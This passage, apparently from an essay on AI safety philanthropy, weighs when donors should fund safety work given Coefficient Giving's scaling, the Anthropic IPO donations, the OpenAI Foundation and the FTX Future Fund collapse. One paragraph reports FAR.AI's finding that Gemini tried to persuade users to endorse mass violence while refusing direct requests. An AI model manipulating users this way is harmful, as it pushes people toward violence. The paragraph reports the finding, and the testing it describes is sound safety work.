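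*The practical value of flawed models* defends acting on uncertain forecasts. It accepts that governments may be hurt more by overreacting to an early date than by ignoring it, but argues that this depends on how much legitimacy people lose if they are wrong and how much early action achieves if they are right. If an advocate thinks an early date has a 25% chance of being right, a public warning is worth giving only if the benefit of being right is more than three times the harm of being wrong. At 50%, the benefit only has to exceed the harm. She can reduce the harm by always stating the chance that the date is wrong.

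Forecasters can also lose credibility by staying quiet about early dates. Most of the forecasters Todd scored had expected too little progress. Someone who assumed that what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done fairly well.

The pause letter failed more plainly, since no leading developer paused. Musk signed it in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, which made it easier to doubt the signatories' motives. In September 2026, two rival companies backed Amodei's call for slower progress, so the letter's failure evidently didn't make such requests impossible. But there is no good evidence that the letter helped.

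### Alarm that leads to poor rules

In 2016 Karnofsky warned that raising the profile of AI risk could lead to exaggerated media coverage and then premature regulation. He thought rules at that time would probably slow down useful and mostly harmless systems, or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed regulation might also become hostile to any discussion of risk. He added that a funder could make this worse, because people paid to think about misuse have a reason to attract attention to it. He proposed, among other remedies, supporting institutions credible enough to say when regulation was a bad idea, even if that meant arguing against it for the foreseeable future.

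The early AI rules that the EU delayed and Colorado weakened dealt mainly with decisions such as hiring, so they had little to do with fear of an AI takeover. The state laws prompted by worries about catastrophe are narrow, and Congress has passed no such laws. So far, these worries seem to have led to too little regulation more often than too much.

Karnofsky was more accurate about hostility, although the strongest hostility has come from investors and companies rather than researchers. His warning about bad rules could still come true after a serious accident, when legislators may pass whatever draft is available. Advocates of early action reply that this is a reason to write and test a careful bill beforehand. That seems right for bills on reporting and outside testing, but less so for a bill that requires one technical fix.

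### One approach and a few leaders

A young field can also settle too soon on the ideas of whoever joined first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei had helped persuade Karnofsky that AI might arrive soon, and both advisers helped write the 2016 research agenda and develop training on human feedback. A few friends thus influenced the forecast, the choice of problems and a very large grant.

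In 2016 Karnofsky listed the possibility that he was in an "echo chamber" among his main reservations, and he asked 35 researchers outside his circle, particularly sceptics, to talk with him. He spoke to 25 and met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the people most likely to correct him were under-represented.

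The defence is that almost all the experts knew each other, so a funder who avoided friends would have had few left to consult. The group's main technical bet, on deep learning, also turned out well, while MIRI's search for a different basis for AI largely failed. But the group could be right about how AI would develop and still be wrong about how to control it. If the leading companies all rely on similar methods, one mistaken assumption could affect all of them.

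Other approaches can still get funding. Bengio writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars to LawZero's work, but that commitment came nine years after the OpenAI grant. A small donor could set aside perhaps a fifth of her money for competent groups whose leaders disagree with the largest funders. This also guards against the problem Ord saw in movements that grow too fast, since newcomers tend to copy whichever group is biggest.

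### A checklist before acting

A donor, researcher or advocate can test a proposed step with four questions.

1. Is it reversible? A donor can decline to renew a grant, but she can't take back the credibility it gave the recipient, and nobody can make a published method secret again. She should want stronger evidence before a step of this kind than before a one-year research grant.
2. Who else will react? OpenAI's founders thought about Google, but a new competitor also changed what other companies and investors did. An advocate should list the rivals, opponents and possible allies who will notice her step, and ask one person from each group what they would do next.
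3. Would it still look right if AI came ten years later? Training researchers passes this test easily. A campaign that depends on a disaster in 2027 doesn't, unless the law it asks for would also be worth having in 2037.
4. What early sign would show that it is failing? Open Philanthropy set some good questions in advance, such as whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. But it also planned to ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI groups, so faster progress at OpenAI would have counted in favour of the grant. The sign should be something that would count against the step, and someone who didn't propose the step should be the one to look for it.

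## Moving money early in practice

Donors who *front-load* their giving spend more in the next year or two than they would if they spread it evenly. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, now front-loads on a large scale. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

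### How Coefficient Giving sped up

The head of this work at Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as one reason for the change, citing AI agents that write code and the leading companies' revenue growth. Another is that new donors may soon arrive, and organisations will use the new money better if they have already grown. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because hiring and planning take months however much money a group has. It thinks most of its grants would be worth making even if AI took much longer to develop.

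Coefficient Giving has also cut its procedures, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. Twelve days after he first spoke with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

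Even at this pace, Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. In late 2025 it had three people investigating technical safety grants, who handled more than $140 million that year. The team had tripled in size, and its grants had grown from $40 million the year before, with about the same impact per dollar by its own estimate. That suggests the smaller team hadn't had time to review some good proposals.

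Other funders are much smaller. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, had just over £27 million in February, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

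### When the new money can arrive

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, with an offer price of $83. KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million of their shares in the offering for nearly $2 billion in cash. But most of the 80% they have promised to donate is in shares they can't sell yet. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that the promise isn't legally binding and that the offering documents say the founders can withdraw it.

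Anthropic's staff have made pledges too. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that the pledges are worth about $23 billion. Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones, which could add another $53 billion. The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund, whose first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that the fund, unlike a private foundation, has no minimum yearly payout because Anthropic owns it outright.

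Restrictions on selling will delay much of this money. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. For later sales, they must set the number, price and date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the founders can transfer up to 29% of their holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They can transfer the rest about a year after the offering.

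The table shows estimates of when each group's money could lead to new work, using spring 2027 as the date for most staff shares. The estimates allow four months to choose and pay a grant and another six for the recipient to hire people.

| Source of money | Shares available | Grant paid | New staff at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% of staff shares | November 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 |
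| Most staff shares | About April 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| First 29% of founders' shares | By mid-May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| Rest of founders' shares | By mid-November 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 |

Some of the new money could arrive sooner. Coefficient Giving has shown that a grant can take 12 days, and Transformer reported that current and former staff had a chance to sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. It could also arrive much later, because many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which give the donor a tax deduction at once but set no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity. On the table's assumptions, most of the new money won't fund any work before 2028. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then.

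The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is richer still but has given little so far. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation had $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that this commitment had no time frame.

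Taylor, the foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. It has since approved that much and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). At $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to meet its full commitment. Only part of the money will go to AI safety, since Taylor lists four programmes and the safety of AI models is one of three topics within one of them. If the money were split equally among the programmes, and then among the topics within each, model safety would get about $83 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

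### Giving before the wave

Some people who work on AI safety argue that small donors have unusual leverage until this money arrives. Large funders tend to choose from organisations that already exist, so whoever pays for a new group's first year helps decide which groups those funders can expand later.

The value of early funding depends mostly on what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor spends $500,000 to start an organisation that has a 20% chance of later winning $20 million from a large funder. If that funder's next-best grant would have been three-quarters as good, giving the money to the new organisation adds $5 million in value. The expected gain is then $1 million, twice what the donor spent. But if there was an even chance that someone else would have started the same organisation, the expected gain falls to $500,000, which only equals what the donor spent. The argument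 for funding early is therefore strongest for projects that nobody else is likely to start.

Early money can also meet a deadline that larger, later gifts would miss. The European Union's AI Office needed better tests before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even when it refused a direct request to do so. Google then reduced Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge published its account before the deadline, so the account can't show whether the new tests were ready or made a difference. But an Anthropic employee whose shares become available in April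 2027 couldn't have used them to pay for the tests in time.

Some groups also need donors with no stake in AI companies. An evaluator that tests OpenAI's models would look less independent if it took money from a foundation whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. So would a critic or auditor of Anthropic that took money from Anthropic's founders or staff. Even Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, although KSL reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. A donor whose money didn't come from AI could do more good by funding a watchdog than by giving the same amount to a research group that any of these funders would support.

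Giving sooner may not help. A project that looks short of money today may get a grant from an Anthropic employee in August, so an early donor would only have brought its funding forward by eight months. That may still matter if it lets the group hire in January, but it's worth much less than paying for work that would never have happened otherwise. The new donations could also be smaller than people expect. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, an article in Spear's, quotes the philanthropy consultant Ben Morton Wright, who said before the offering that he saw no hard evidence yet of billions being committed.

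If staff time is the main limit, more money may just raise salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher pay to compete for talent. Higher pay helps if it draws people out of AI companies, but if two safety groups bid for the same researcher, the field gets no extra work. A donor who knows the subject well can contribute her own time as a grantmaker. One who doesn't might do more good by funding another independent evaluator than by giving to a group she can't judge.

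Faster decisions also lead to more mistakes. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good proposals, but nobody can yet tell whether its 2026 grants are as good as its 2024 ones. An initial grant with a later review, as in Tsimerman's case, reduces the damage from a bad choice. Charities may also change their plans to suit new donors. Sarah Wolfolds, a Cornell researcher who studies nonprofits, told The New Indian Express that they tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is".

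### Ways to give sooner

A multi-year commitment lets an organisation hire people who wouldn't leave a secure job for a one-year post. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. But the donor gives up some freedom to change her mind. She can keep part of it by paying the first two years up front and making the third year's payment depend on a result both sides have agreed.

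In *regranting*, a donor gives budgets to several people who know the field and lets each choose grants without a committee. Platforms such as Manifund organise this. Regranting saves the donor time and reaches projects that a large funder would miss. But regrantors may favour their friends, so the donor should publish their choices and ask them to declare personal ties.

Someone with shares she can't sell yet could borrow money, give it away now and repay the loan later, but the shares could fall before she can sell them. The day after Anthropic's shares listed, they fell by as much as 10% before trading opened, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). Agreements that restrict sales often stop people from using the shares as security, so she may have to borrow against a house or other savings. She could also lose matching donations from the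 company. An employee who qualifies for three extra shares for each one she donates can turn $1 million of stock into $4 million for charity. If she instead donates $1 million of borrowed money and later sells that stock to repay the loan, charity loses the $3 million match.

Two donors with different interests can avoid the loan by swapping donations. Suppose the employee wants to support AI safety before spring, and a friend with cash normally gives to malaria charities. The friend gives $1 million to a safety group this month, and the employee directs $1 million of her matched gift to malaria charities in May. The safety group gets its money early, and the malaria charities wait only five months for theirs. The friend has to trust the employee, since her promise may be hard to enforce, and both should get tax advice first.

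American law limits how much of this money can go into politics. A gift to an ordinary charity is tax-deductible, but the charity can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Another type of nonprofit, a 501(c)(4), can lobby freely and do some election work, but gifts to it aren't deductible. For a donor in the top tax bracket, the deduction is worth up to about 35 cents per dollar, so a dollar given to a 501(c)(4) has to do roughly one and a half times as much good as a dollar given to a charity.

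Individuals could give a candidate at most $7,000 across the primary and general elections in the 2026 cycle. Apart from super PAC support, a candidate therefore needs many donors, even if each one is rich. Anthropic has said its Public Benefit Fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving, according to The New Indian Express, and money in a donor-advised fund can't go to a campaign. A donor who may want to pay for advocacy in 2027 should keep that money outside any charitable account.

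### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has planned around a large influx of money before. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX launched the Future Fund, which hoped to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It prioritised speed and ran a regranting programme with more than 100 people. By September it had committed about $160 million. People left jobs and started organisations because they expected the money to continue.

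On 10 November the fund's whole team resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Groups that had been promised money but not yet paid got nothing from the fund, and some that had been paid had to return the money. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Other funders couldn't fill the gap at once. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area while it worked out how much less money was available, so groups with no link to FTX also suffered.

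The fund's quick decisions helped people build up commitments faster than anyone checked where the money came from, though they didn't cause the collapse. If an organisation with $1 million in the bank raises its yearly spending from $1 million to $3 million because of promised funding that never arrives, its money will run out in four months instead of twelve. It should hire permanent staff only with money it has received, and use promised money for work it can stop. A donor can help by paying in advance and telling grantees early if she won't renew their grants.

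Anthropic is a much safer source of money than FTX was. It is a listed company with audited accounts, and a fall in its share price wouldn't let creditors reclaim past gifts. But its founders can change their minds about giving, and a lower share price could shrink a planned gift before it arrives. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told KSL that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders helps less if all of them own AI shares. A group supported by an Anthropic founder, the OpenAI Foundation and an investor in chipmakers could lose all three in the same market crash. It should work out whether it could survive if AI shares fell by half.

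### Ten million dollars now or in 2029

The donor with $10 million can compare giving it all this month with giving it all in December 2029. In this example, her investments earn 5% a year after inflation, so she would have about $11.6 million by then. She also learns enough while waiting to choose grants that do 30% more good. But by 2029 new donors have paid for many of the best projects, so a dollar buys only 70% of what it buys today.

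A grant takes a year to produce results, and is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. A gift this month therefore needs AI to arrive after December 2027, and a gift in December 2029 needs it to arrive after December 2030. Ord's forecast gives those chances as roughly 97% and 85%. The November forecast, with a 25% chance of arrival in each year after 2027, gives 50% and 21%. The value of waiting, in millions of today's dollars, is

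11.6 × 1.3 × 0.7 × (chance that AI arrives after December 2030)

| Forecast | Give now | Give in December 2029 | The two are equal if a 2029 dollar buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 9.7 | 9.0 | 76 cents' worth |
| Equal weight on both | 7.4 | 5.6 | 92 cents' worth |
| AI Futures Project, November | 5.0 | 2.2 | $1.58's worth |

Giving now does better on every forecast, but on Ord's, waiting would do better if crowding were only slightly milder than assumed. If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, a dollar given in 2029 does as much good as 76 cents given now once total spending has risen by about a third. Coefficient Giving's spending almost tripled in 2026 alone, so total spending seems likely to rise by more than a third. But organisations that grow now will be able to use more money well in 2029. If they grew as fast as funding and there were no crowding, waiting would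 do better on Ord's forecast and, by a small margin, when both forecasts get equal weight.

The chance of being too late could also change whether she should wait. If a 2029 dollar does buy 70 cents' worth, she should wait only if she thinks the chance of AI arriving in the three years after December 2027 is less than about 5%. Ord's forecast puts that chance at about 12%.

Higher returns favour waiting. With equal weight on the forecasts, giving now and waiting are equally good if her investments earn about 15% a year. If they grew tenfold, as MacAskill and Davidson think possible, she should wait unless a dollar in 2029 bought less than about 11 cents does today. That might happen, because a boom in AI shares large enough to make her ten times richer would also enrich the other donors.

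The earlier rule, under which she would give about $4 million in 2027, didn't account for other donors. Allowing for them, she should probably give most of the $10 million before the new money arrives in the spring. She can't properly check that many grants alone in four months, so she could give two years of funding upfront to two or three groups she already knows, and another $1 million to regrantors. She might also keep $1 million until the end of 2027 for good organisations whose larger funders fail to pay.
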